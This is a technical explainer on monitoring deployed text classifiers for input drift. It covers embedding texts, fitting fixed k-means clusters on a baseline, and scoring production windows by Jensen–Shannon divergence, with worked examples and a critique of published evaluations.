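# Detecting Input Drift in Deployed Language Models by Clustering Text Embeddings and Comparing Them with Jensen–Shannon Divergence

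## What the monitor measures and why text makes it difficult

Input drift is a change in the distribution of inputs that a deployed machine-learning model receives. A drift monitor measures how far recent inputs differ from an older reference set, typically as one number per hour or per day. For models that take text as input, one common monitor turns each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and tracks how each cluster's share of the traffic changes. People use this monitor because it needs no record of whether the model's answers were right, but without that record its number can't measure the model's accuracy.

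Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software and uses a classifier to give each support ticket a category and a priority. Support agents usually do this work by hand, which directly slows the handling of requests, according to *AI-based Classification of Customer Support Tickets* (2024). In March the company launches a card reader, and customers start writing in about readers that will not pair with their phones. The classifier learned from tickets written before the reader existed. It has no category for hardware, so it files the new tickets under "login problems" or "bugs". Nothing crashes, and every ticket still gets a category as quickly as before. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently when their inputs change.

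Measuring accuracy requires labels, meaning the correct category for each ticket, and the company learns those only after an agent has dealt with the customer. A similar delay occurs in practice at Microsoft's Azure cloud, where each engineering team can have a model that determines whether a network incident is the team's to fix. The label exists only once an operator has found the root cause, which *Matchmaker* (Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reports takes several hours to a week. In a year-long study of this system and another that predicts processor load, the paper found accuracy drops of up to 40%, even though Microsoft retrained the first model weekly and the second daily.

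A week is short compared with the delays in some other fields. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical outcomes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found 15 that report labels arriving late, never arriving, or being removed by corrective action. For example, if the classifier closes a ticket as spam, no agent opens it, and nobody finds out that it was a complaint. Privacy rules can make labels even harder to get for chat assistants. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system with hundreds of millions of users whose queries the developers may not read.

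*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how late labels delay a simulated alarm that goes off once a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) has dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps, and with labels a month late, it never came within the simulation's 20 steps. The last result is largely due to the length of the simulation, since a month amounts to 18 of the 20 steps, but waiting for labels delays alarms in production too, whereas the inputs are available on the first day.

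### Which changes show up in the inputs

Let X be the input, here the text of a ticket, and Y the correct output, here the ticket's correct category. P(X) is the distribution of ticket texts, P(Y) is the share of tickets that belong to each category, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each category given the text. The joint distribution is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either factor can change.

Input drift is any change in P(X), whether or not the right answers also change. The card-reader tickets are an example because their texts are new, but the right category for an old-style billing ticket has not changed.

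In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the way tickets of a given category read, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that reads chest X-rays. The model flags about 0.1% of patients as having pneumonia for months, then 5% in January. More people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on the X-ray as before.

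An input monitor can usually detect label shift because P(X) is the sum of P(Y) · P(X|Y) over all categories, so a new mix of categories tends to produce a new mix of texts. For example, if billing tickets rise from 20% to 40% of the total after a price increase, and 90% of billing tickets but only 5% of other tickets fall in a certain cluster, that cluster's share rises from 22% to 39%. No cluster's share would change if billing tickets and other tickets fell in each cluster at the same rate. Lipton and colleagues prove a similar result for a classifier's predictions. Under label shift, the true category shares have changed exactly when the predicted shares have, provided that the training data cover every category and the classifier distinguishes the categories well enough (formally, its confusion matrix is invertible).

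Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), and it often accompanies the other kinds of drift. In an epidemic, for example, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so label shift changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X). Concept drift is troublesome when it occurs alone, because the inputs don't change. If the company moves refunds from the billing team to a new returns team, customers will write the same tickets as before, but the classifier will be wrong about every refund.

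A monitor that reads only inputs cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) the same. Any such monitor computes some statistic T(X) from the inputs, and if P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of T(X). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and reports a test in which pure concept drift changed its label-free measures by exactly zero, in every time window and in both domains. A better embedding or a finer set of clusters would not help. People who use such monitors rely instead on the assumption that the inputs and the right answers often change together, which *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies behind label-free detectors in general.

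Terms for drift are used inconsistently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists "virtual drift" and "data drift" as names for a change in P(X), and "real drift" and "concept drift" as names for a change in P(Y|X), but it uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution of the data. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (Liu, Lu and Zhang, 2020) also uses the term this way. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for detecting concept drift but states that the algorithm tests only whether P(X) has changed. A product advertised as detecting concept drift may well test only for changes in P(X) too.

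### Measuring drift in one column of numbers

Every drift score compares two sets of data, a baseline and a production window. The baseline is a fixed reference dataset, such as a sample of the training data or the traffic from the first month after launch. The production window is the set of live inputs gathered over one period, which the monitor compares with the baseline as a group. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployment with a baseline of 500,000 search queries and 24-hour windows of roughly 17,000 queries each. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) reports that Amazon's monitoring service works in hourly batches.

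The meaning of the score depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the training data, the score measures how much live traffic differs from that data, and it may be high on launch day. If the baseline is the first month of traffic, the score can stay near zero even if the model never suited its users.

For a single numeric column the comparison is easy. Take the length of each ticket in words. Cut the range into intervals, count the share of tickets in each interval, and do this once for the baseline and once for the window:

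| Words in ticket | Baseline | Production window |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 40% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 30% | 30% |
| 101–200 | 20% | 30% |
| over 200 | 10% | 20% |

Each column of shares is a histogram, and each interval is a bin. A divergence measures the difference between two distributions as a single number. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 for identical histograms to 1 bit for histograms with no overlap. Here it is 0.044 bits.

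A histogram's bins can be regions of any shape, not just intervals, and the method for text depends on this. *QuantTree* (Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues, 2018) defines a histogram as a set of K regions that together cover the whole space without overlapping, each paired with the probability that a data point falls inside it.

### Why the same recipe fails for text

Text is not naturally numeric, so the monitor first needs to represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Gupta and colleagues used 300 numbers per text in their main experiments, so each text becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space.

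Dividing each embedding axis into 10 intervals, as one would for a single column, gives 100 bins for two axes, 1,000 for three and 10³⁰⁰ for 300. A baseline of 500,000 texts can occupy at most 500,000 of those bins, so almost every live text would land in a bin that holds no baseline text. The two histograms would barely overlap, and the divergence would be close to its maximum even on a day when nothing had changed. Coarser intervals would not solve the problem, because two per axis still give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bins. Even with only 20 axes, two intervals per axis give more than a million bins, which is more than twice the number of baseline texts.

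One alternative is to monitor each coordinate separately. This takes a manageable 300 histograms of 10 bins each, but it misses changes in how the coordinates vary together. For example, suppose two coordinates can each be +1 or −1. In the baseline they always match, with half the texts at (+1, +1) and half at (−1, −1). In the production window they always differ, with half at (+1, −1) and half at (−1, +1). No production text matches any baseline text, so the joint divergence is 1 bit, the maximum. But each coordinate is still +1 half the time in both sets, so the divergence computed from each separate histogram is zero. The average vector is also the same in both sets, so comparing averages would miss the change too.

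That example is extreme, but changes like it do happen. Hinder and colleagues note that drift can consist solely of a changed correlation between features, which is nearly impossible for people to spot unaided. Fiddler, a company that sells model monitoring, adds that even when a single coordinate does move, an engineer learns very little from it, much as one learns little about a photograph from a change in one pixel.

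### The monitor in five steps

The clustering method keeps the histogram and gives up the grid. It lets the baseline decide where the bins go.

1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns every baseline text and every live text into a vector. The same model has to do both, or the distances between them mean nothing.
2. **Cluster the baseline.** An algorithm such as k-means divides the baseline vectors into k groups and records the centroid of each, which is the mean of its vectors. The share of baseline texts in each group forms the baseline's cluster histogram.
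3. **Assign live texts.** Each text in the production window goes to the cluster whose centroid is nearest, and the resulting shares form a second histogram over the same k bins. The centroids stay where the baseline put them.
4. **Compare.** Jensen–Shannon divergence turns the two histograms into one drift score for the window.
5. **Alert.** If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor notifies someone, who then has to find out what changed.

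Gupta and colleagues mostly set k to 10, which replaces 10³⁰⁰ bins with 10. Every bin holds plenty of baseline texts. Because each cluster is a region of the whole space, clustering can also detect changes in how coordinates combine. In the two-coordinate example, the baseline clusters would form around (+1, +1) and (−1, −1).

That example also shows how the score can miss a shift. The live points (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) are equally far from both centroids, so if ties broke evenly, each cluster would keep its half share and the score would be zero. Card-reader tickets pose a milder version of the same problem. They have no cluster of their own because the clusters date from before the reader existed, so they go to the nearest old centroids, perhaps one for problems with the mobile app. If that cluster's share grows from 8% to 20%, the score rises. It would not rise if the tickets happened to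 spread over the clusters in the same proportions as the baseline. Rabanser and colleagues concede that for any method that compresses its inputs before testing them, one can construct a shift that the compression hides, though they guess that such shifts are very rare unless someone is trying to cause them.

### Where the method came from

Statisticians were using histograms to detect changes in multivariate data streams well before anyone applied them to embeddings, and they already knew that the number of bins in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Boracchi and colleagues trace alternatives to the grid back to a tree-based scheme from 2006. Their own method, QuantTree, creates one bin at a time by splitting along a randomly chosen coordinate, at a point that leaves a preset share of the training data in the bin. This lets users choose the number of bins regardless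 of the number of dimensions. They also proved that, when there is no change, a test statistic computed on these bins has the same distribution whatever distribution the data come from, so one can compute alarm thresholds in advance from synthetic data.

Liu and colleagues objected that such trees divide space into boxes that cut across the natural groups in the data, which makes a detected change hard to interpret and can hide some changes. Their equal-intensity k-means, published in 2020, uses clusters as the bins, adjusts them so that each holds enough data, and compares the counts with Pearson's chi-square test.

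Gupta and colleagues applied the idea to text in December 2023. They cite both earlier methods and acknowledge that theirs is similar to that of Liu and colleagues, which dealt with numerical and categorical data. They argue that trees are inefficient for embeddings because trees split one coordinate at a time, and the structure in these vectors rarely lines up with the axes. They used ordinary k-means and replaced the chi-square test, which detects whether a distribution has changed, with JSD, which measures how much it has changed.

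Four of the paper's five authors worked at Fiddler, which sells the monitor as part of its platform and describes the method as "patent-pending", so they had a commercial interest in the results. Gupta and colleagues do report experiments on three public datasets and lessons from 18 months of deployment, which is more than most vendors offer. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation.

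A newer, related method uses histograms without clustering. Levit and colleagues describe each user query along 21 dimensions. A language model classifies the query on some of these, such as intent, tone and expected output format, and others, such as length, come directly from the query's metadata. The researchers compare the histograms by Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. Because the bins are named in advance, engineers don't have to guess what a cluster contains, but someone has to write the list of categories and revise it when users start asking for something new.

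## Turning text into vectors

The steps after embedding use only the vectors. If the embedding model gives support tickets about card readers the same vectors as tickets about logins, no choice of clusters or divergence can separate them.

### From a ticket to a point

An embedding model, or encoder, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a vector for each token. These vectors depend on context, so "reader" gets different vectors in "card reader" and "dear reader". A ticket of 80 tokens yields 80 vectors, but the monitor uses one vector per ticket, so the encoder pools the 80 into one.

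Mean pooling averages the token vectors. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which suits models that process text from left to right, because only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Other encoders put a special marker in front of the text and keep the marker's vector. With any of these methods, the single vector holds less detail than the full set of token vectors. If a twenty-sentence email contains one sentence about the card reader, mean pooling gives that sentence about a twentieth of the weight, so the email's vector is close to what it would be without that sentence.

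Encoders also have a maximum input length and ignore any text beyond it. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cut online comments off at 256 tokens, and *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 512. A customer who pastes a long error log above the question may push the question past the limit, and then the vector represents only the log. Boilerplate causes false drift. If the company's contact form starts adding a privacy notice to the top of every ticket, all the vectors move even though customers are asking the same things.

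The text that goes into the encoder can matter more than the choice of encoder. Karimov and colleagues tracked topics in six years of papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and compared their clusters with a hand-made taxonomy. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the taxonomy was 0.47 for clusters of whole abstracts, 0.53 for single sentences, and 0.57 for single claims that a language model had extracted from the abstracts. Using a different encoder on whole abstracts changed agreement by only 0.01. Support emails often mix several subjects too, so splitting them might help, but long emails would then dominate the histogram. Karimov and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each paper at most once per cluster.

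Many encoders finish by dividing each vector by its own length, so that every text becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. People usually compare texts by the cosine of the angle θ between their vectors, whereas k-means uses Euclidean distance. For two unit vectors u and v, these amount to the same thing:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

For embeddings scaled to length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a squared Euclidean distance of 0.2, and a cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a squared distance of 1. The distance always falls as the cosine similarity rises, so both measures rank a text's neighbours in the same order.

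The equivalence does not quite hold for centroids. Averaging unit vectors that point in different directions gives a centroid shorter than 1, and the more a cluster spreads out, the shorter its centroid. Suppose a tight cluster has a centroid of length 0.9 and a loose one has a centroid of length 0.5. A text whose cosine is 0.65 with the first and 0.63 with the second is closer to the tight cluster by angle. But its squared Euclidean distances to the two centroids are 0.64 and 0.62, so k-means puts it in the loose cluster. Rescaling the centroids to length 1 removes the discrepancy. Gupta and colleagues assign texts by Euclidean distance and do not mention rescaling the centroids.

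### The model's own vectors or a separate encoder's

Most neural text models already compute vectors as they produce their output, and a monitor can use those instead of a separate encoder's. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this with real user prompts to chatbots in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They averaged the token vectors in the final layer of the model whose performance they were studying, to avoid depending on an outside encoder's biases. The model's own vectors also respond mainly to differences that the model detects. If customers become ruder and the ticket classifier does not use tone, its vectors may hardly move, while a general-purpose encoder's might move a lot.

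A monitor that uses the deployed model's internal vectors misses the distinctions that the model itself misses. A classifier that never learned about hardware may place card-reader tickets among the login problems, and the monitor should reveal exactly that confusion. The model's vectors also change every time the company retrains it, whereas a separate encoder can stay the same for years and serve several models at once. A company that rents a language model over the internet often cannot access the internal vectors, so a separate encoder seems the better default unless the deployed model is stable and its vectors are easy to get. There is no choice to make when the model takes an encoder's vectors as its input, as in a demonstration by Gupta and colleagues, who trained a topic classifier directly on OpenAI's embeddings.

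Seegmiller and Preum's results show that the choice of embedding model can greatly affect how much drift is detected. One of their measures, the Δ-score, is the probability that a random later prompt is at least as typical of the earlier prompts as a random earlier prompt is. A value of 0.5 means no shift. With vectors from Llama3-8B, prompts from different periods had an average score of 0.496, almost the same as the 0.499 for random samples, so someone who used only Llama would have concluded that the prompts had barely changed. Vectors from two Qwen2.5 models gave averages of 0.418 and 0.405 for prompts from different periods.

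The disagreement was much smaller on MAUVE, which divides the embedding space into cells before comparing the two sets, much as the clustering monitor does. MAUVE is near 1 for similar sets and near 0 for very different ones. It was between 0.51 and 0.55 with all three models, compared with 0.96 for random samples. This is mildly encouraging for cluster histograms, although three models from two families are a small sample.

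### Six encoders on three datasets

Gupta and colleagues wanted to know which embeddings make the clustering monitor respond most strongly to a change. They built or found shifts in three public datasets:

| Dataset | Baseline | Production data | Source of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | Random 40% of 8,966 posts | Sets of 4,000 posts | More or fewer posts from chosen topics |
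| Civil Comments (online comments) | 40% of the comments | Sets of 600 comments | More or fewer comments about chosen groups of people |
| Amazon Fine Food Reviews | Reviews from 2006 and 2007 | Reviews from later years, up to 2012 | Whatever changed over time |

The newsgroup posts fall into five broad topics: science, computers, religion, recreation and items for sale. Each comment in Civil Comments has tags for the groups it mentions, such as "female" or "Muslim". By raising or lowering the share of one topic or tag, the researchers could make production sets with shifts ranging from mild to severe. They had no such control over the Amazon reviews, and nobody knows how much those reviews changed.

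The six embeddings differ widely in age and method. TF-IDF counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, and uses no neural network. Word2Vec gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes vectors that depend on context. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, also from 2018, embeds whole sentences. The last two, Ada-001 and Ada-002, are embedding models that OpenAI hosts. To make the comparison fair, Gupta and colleagues gave every embedding 300 dimensions, truncating longer vectors, and used 10 clusters throughout.

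Word2Vec responded poorly on all three datasets. TF-IDF and BERT did well in some scenarios and badly in others, which the researchers suggest could be due to particular vocabulary or model settings. The Universal Sentence Encoder and both Ada models did well everywhere, but none was consistently the best.

The three encoders that worked well were trained to represent whole texts, whereas BERT, which was unreliable, was trained mainly to fill in missing words. This difference could plausibly explain the results, though six encoders are too few to establish it. The paper's title attributes the advantage to "language model-based embeddings", which doesn't quite fit the results, because BERT is also a language model and the much older Universal Sentence Encoder performed about as well as OpenAI's models.

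A second experiment tested how many of each vector's coordinates the monitor needs. Gupta and colleagues fixed one shift per dataset, for example a set of newsgroup posts with 60% about science. They then picked coordinates at random, clustered the shortened vectors, and computed the drift score, repeating this five times for each number of coordinates. The score rose with the number of coordinates and began to level off at around 256, whether the full vector had 512 or 1,536. So a small random part of a large vector, such as Ada-002's, was enough. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such vectors may hold a lot of redundant information.

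This makes sense because the squared distance from a text to a centroid is a sum over all coordinates, and a random sample of a few hundred usually gives a good estimate of that sum. A rough estimate is enough because the monitor only has to find the nearest of ten centroids. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the levelling-off may be due to their use of ten clusters, and finer clusters might need more coordinates. In a separate experiment, adding clusters beyond ten barely improved the score. At least for coarse clusters, a company could cut its storage by five sixths by keeping 256 of the 1,536 numbers in each Ada-002 embedding.

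### Why a higher score is not enough

Gupta and colleagues call the strength of the response "drift sensitivity" and propose it as a metric for choosing between embeddings. But a high score under a shift is hard to interpret without knowing the score when nothing has shifted. Suppose that on the day the card reader launches, encoder A scores 0.10 and encoder B scores 0.05, while on ordinary days A's score rises as high as 0.12 and B's never exceeds 0.02. A is twice as sensitive by this metric, but any threshold that catches the launch with A will also cause false alarms. With B, a threshold between 0.02 and 0.05 catches the launch without them.

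A drift score can be surprisingly large even when nothing has shifted. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examines comments by 342 code reviewers and measures how far each reviewer's average embedding moved between the first and second half of their comments. The mean cosine distance was 0.444. After the researchers shuffled each reviewer's comments at random to remove any effect of time, the mean distance was still 0.330. The difference was statistically clear, but about three quarters of the original score had nothing to do with change over time.

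Detection rates are also hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025), one detector correctly located 87% of the drifts in a set of dialogues, but it also raised an alarm in 99% of the dialogues without drift. It was therefore no more useful than a rule that always declares drift at the fourth message. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2025) tests the cluster histogram with Jensen–Shannon divergence on social media posts and reports a detection rate of 75%, but it gives no false-alarm rate, so it's impossible to tell whether that result is good.

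Gupta and colleagues report neither false-alarm rates nor detection rates. Their plots for 20 Newsgroups and Civil Comments mark the mix of texts that matches the baseline, which shows roughly how low each encoder's score falls there. But they did not draw many samples at that mix to see how much the score varies, which matters more with 600 comments than with 4,000 posts. The Amazon plot has no comparable point, though they could have added one by comparing one random half of the 2006–07 reviews with the other.

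So the experiment is decent evidence against Word2Vec, which hardly responded to large shifts that the researchers created on purpose. It doesn't show how the three good encoders rank against each other or how often any of them would raise a false alarm.

### Tests on newer encoders

The newest of the six encoders, Ada-002, dates from 2022. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover several later encoders, but they use other clustering methods or detectors, so none directly updates the results of Gupta and colleagues.

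*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift* has the clearest comparison between neural embeddings and word counts, because it counts false alarms. Its detectors compare new messages with a reference set of normal ones. Each detector's score is the average of the share of drifts it located correctly and the share of drift-free dialogues it did not flag. TF-IDF scored 0.581 and embeddings scored 0.715, but the embedding version still raised false alarms in 35% of the 84 drift-free dialogues. When the researchers tuned the detector on a small official training set, which had only seven drift-free dialogues, it scored 0.486 on the official test set, no better than chance.

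Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, also report both kinds of error. They used the encoder multilingual-e5-large to embed abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, and most of the statistical tests they tried could tell the two sets apart with moderate sample sizes. But their own test did not keep its false-alarm rate at the intended 5% when they used its theoretical formula. They fixed this by repeatedly shuffling texts between the two sets and comparing the original test result with the shuffled results. The embeddings therefore contained ample information to distinguish the sets, and the errors came from the method used to test for a difference.

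Neural encoders and word counts can give different results about which texts are drifting. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much the writing of people and of language models changes over time. The people's writing moved more in most matched pairs when measured with two neural encoders, the large E5 and the much smaller MiniLM, but in only about a quarter of them when measured with TF-IDF. Neither result is wrong, because people changed more in what they wrote about and the models changed more in their choice of words. Neural encoders are the better choice for a company that cares about new topics, but TF-IDF might be better at detecting that customers have started to use a new product name.

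Karimov and colleagues made the broadest comparison of encoders. They had found 15 topics in the EMNLP papers that grew or shrank between 2020 and 2025, and they repeated the analysis with nine other ways of embedding the same claims, including BGE, E5-large, Nomic, MiniLM and TF-IDF. All nine matched the original direction of change for at least 11 of the 15 topics, and six matched it for 14 or more. The clusters agreed much less. The neural alternatives scored between 0.37 and 0.75 against the original on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Larger encoders were not necessarily closer to the original, since E5-large came last and the small MiniLM matched 14 of the 15 directions.

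If this carries over to k-means, two good encoders will usually both show that card-reader tickets are increasing, but they will produce different clusters and drift scores. A threshold chosen for one encoder would be arbitrary for the other. It makes sense to choose an encoder by testing a few on one's own data, with some windows that contain an artificial shift and many that don't.

### When the encoder changes version

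The encoder's maker will eventually release a new version, which will give every ticket a different vector even if its text is the same. If the monitor keeps comparing new vectors with centroids computed from the old version's vectors, its score will no longer measure input drift.

The failure is obvious when the vectors differ in length. Ada-001 produces 1,024 numbers and Ada-002 produces 1,536, so a program that tried to compare the two would crash. When the lengths match, the failure is worse because it is harder to notice. Suppose the new version arranged all texts exactly as the old one did, but rotated the whole arrangement. Distances among the new vectors would be the same as before, and a search engine that used only new vectors would work perfectly. The old centroids, however, would be in arbitrary places relative to the texts, and the monitor would probably report enormous drift.

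Sahoo and colleagues studied the same problem in safety classifiers, which read a language model's vectors and decide whether a text is harmful. They took 10,000 texts from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and embedded them with two Qwen models. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 70% of the texts. They then perturbed the vectors of the test texts to imitate an update of the underlying model, without retraining the classifier. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

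Before the disturbance, the ROC-AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It hardly changed while the size of the disturbance, σ, was below 0.01, but it was close to 0.5 once σ passed 0.02. At σ = 0.028, it was 0.4975. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8.

The main form of the experiment adds random noise with σ = 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. This noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 and turns a unit vector by about 31°. The paper describes the turn as about 1°, which is correct only if every vector shifts by a length of 0.02 in one fixed direction. Failure after a 31° turn is much less surprising than failure after a 1° turn, which would make these classifiers extremely fragile.

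The paper also reports a collapse for the fixed-direction shift, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. Adding the same vector to every text's embedding changes every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, so the ranking of the texts, and therefore the ROC-AUC, should stay almost the same. The researchers tested no real model update and list the size of such updates as an open question. The study illustrates well how a component built on old vectors can fail while appearing to work normally, but its numbers are a poor guide to how small a change is dangerous.

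Sahoo and colleagues conclude that every model update requires retraining the classifier. Similarly, a company that changes its drift monitor's encoder has to embed the whole baseline again, fit new clusters, compute a new baseline histogram and set new thresholds. It can do this only if it has kept the baseline texts, because the old vectors are of no use.

Search engines face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they may have to embed billions of documents again. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trains a small function that maps new vectors into the old space and recovers 95–99% of the search results that a full re-embedding would find. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing old vectors in such ways only postpones the work of re-embedding. A drift monitor has little reason to postpone it, because its baseline might hold only 500,000 short texts and errors in the mapping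 could look like drift.

Even after a proper refit, the new scores can't be treated as a continuation of the old series. Karimov and colleagues also tried SPECTER1, the predecessor of the SPECTER2 encoder in their main analysis. With the same texts and clustering method, the two versions gave the same direction for 14 of the 15 trends, but the adjusted Rand index between their clusters was only 0.69. A company can run both versions side by side for a few weeks to learn which scores are normal on the new scale before it switches the old version off.

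If another company hosts the encoder, it could update the encoder without notice. A cheap safeguard is to embed the same hundred texts every day. Their vectors should never change except by rounding, so any other change comes from the encoder or the preprocessing, not from the customers' text.

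## Turning vectors into a cluster histogram

The encoder produces one vector per ticket, and the monitor reduces thousands of these vectors to a few numbers that it can compare from day to day. It runs k-means once on the baseline and then counts how many tickets fall in each cluster.

### How k-means finds clusters

Given a set of vectors and a number k, k-means looks for the division into k groups C₁, …, Cₖ that minimises

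Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

where μⱼ is the mean of group j. This is the total squared distance between the vectors and their own centroids. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every dataset. Most software uses an approximation called Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Pick k starting centroids, for example k random texts from the baseline.
2. Assign each vector to the nearest centroid.
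3. Move each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Neither step can increase the total, so the algorithm always stops, but the division it stops at may be a poor one.

Suppose the baseline has six tickets with two numbers each: A (0, 0), B (0, 4), C (2, 0), D (2, 4), E (7, 0) and F (7, 4). Let k be 2, with A and C as the starting centroids. A and B are closer to A, and the other four are closer to C. The means of these groups, (0, 2) and (4.5, 2), become the new centroids, and the total squared distance from the tickets to their centroids is 49. Now C and D are closer to the first centroid (a squared distance of 8) than to the second (10.25), so they switch groups. The new centroids are (1, 2) and (7, 2), the total falls to 28, and no ticket switches after that.

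If the algorithm starts from A and B instead, it puts A, C and E in one cluster and B, D and F in the other. The centroids are (3, 0) and (3, 4). Every ticket is closest to its own cluster's centroid, so the algorithm stops. The total is 52, almost twice the earlier total. The usual precaution is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

*The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough noise and enough dimensions, Lloyd's algorithm returns almost any division it starts from, so no choice of starting point helps. This happens because each vector pulls its own centroid towards itself, and in a small group this pull can outweigh the real difference between the groups. Hartigan's algorithm, an older variant, corrects for the pull and finds the right clusters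 in the same data.

This probably isn't a serious problem for a drift monitor with a large baseline. The proof applies to two very noisy clusters when the number of dimensions is at least on the order of the cube of the number of vectors. A baseline of 500,000 texts with 300 numbers each has far more vectors than dimensions. A team with only a few hundred baseline texts has more reason to worry, and could reduce the number of dimensions before clustering or use Hartigan's algorithm.

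### From centroids to a drift score

Gupta and colleagues write the steps after embedding as two algorithms. InitializeClusters runs k-means on the baseline and returns the centroids and the baseline's cluster histogram. ComputeDrift counts the live texts nearest to each centroid, divides each count by the number of live texts, and returns the divergence between the resulting histogram and the baseline's.

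In the example, the better run gives a left cluster around (1, 2) with 67% of the baseline and a right cluster around (7, 2) with 33%. Suppose six new tickets arrive:

| Live ticket | Squared distance to (1, 2) | Squared distance to (7, 2) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 37 | Left |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 26 | Left |
| (6, 0) | 29 | 5 | Right |
| (7, 1) | 37 | 1 | Right |
| (7, 4) | 40 | 4 | Right |
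| (8, 3) | 50 | 2 | Right |

The shares are now 33% and 67%, and the divergence from the baseline is 0.082 bits.

### Why the centroids must stay fixed

With the centroids from the worse run, (3, 0) and (3, 4), three live tickets fall in each cluster. The baseline was also split evenly, so the drift score is zero. The traffic, encoder and baseline are the same as before, and only the starting points of k-means differ.

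A monitor that reruns k-means for every window can produce scores that jump around even when the traffic is steady. As printed, ComputeDrift begins by calling InitializeClusters, so someone who copied it literally would refit the clusters every day. Unless they fixed the random seed, Monday's and Tuesday's scores could come from different bins. Gupta and colleagues clearly intend the centroids to stay fixed, and in the deployment they describe, the centroids came from one baseline of 500,000 queries. Refitting on the live texts would be worse, because the clusters would shift with the traffic they are supposed to measure.

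It's safest to save the centroids rather than just the seed, since the same seed can give different clusters after a software update. They belong in one versioned file with the baseline shares, the encoder's version and the preprocessing steps, because a change to any of these makes the others out of date. Fiddler's *Vector Monitoring*, a guide for users of its platform, advises reviewing the clusters regularly to check that they are still meaningful. If a review leads to new clusters, the scores start a new series, as they do after a change of encoder.

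The baseline shares also need care because InitializeClusters counts them on the same texts it used to fit the centroids. Those texts are slightly too close to their own centroids because they helped determine them. Lederman and colleagues calculate the effect for data with equal noise in every direction. In a cluster of c texts, the noise in the squared distance to the centroid is multiplied by 1 − 1/c for a member of the cluster and by 1 + 1/c for a text that wasn't used to fit the centroid.

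The centroids are fitted without the live texts, so live texts look slightly too far from all of them, especially those of small clusters. Some borderline live texts will therefore go to large clusters when similar baseline texts went to small ones, which looks like drift. The distortion is about 2% in each direction (baseline texts look too close, live texts too far) for a cluster of 50 texts and 0.002% for a cluster of 50,000. With a small baseline, the remedy is to fit the centroids on half of the baseline texts and count the cluster shares on the other half. Both then become noisier because each is based on fewer texts.

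### Choosing the number of clusters

Gupta and colleagues tested different values of k on the same fixed shifts they used to test the number of coordinates: newsgroup posts with 60% about science, comments with 60% tagged "female", and Amazon reviews from 2010. The drift score generally rose with k and then levelled off, at around 10 clusters in the first two datasets and 6 or 7 in the third. With TF-IDF, the score was unstable as k changed. They suggest this may be because a few important words fell across cluster boundaries.

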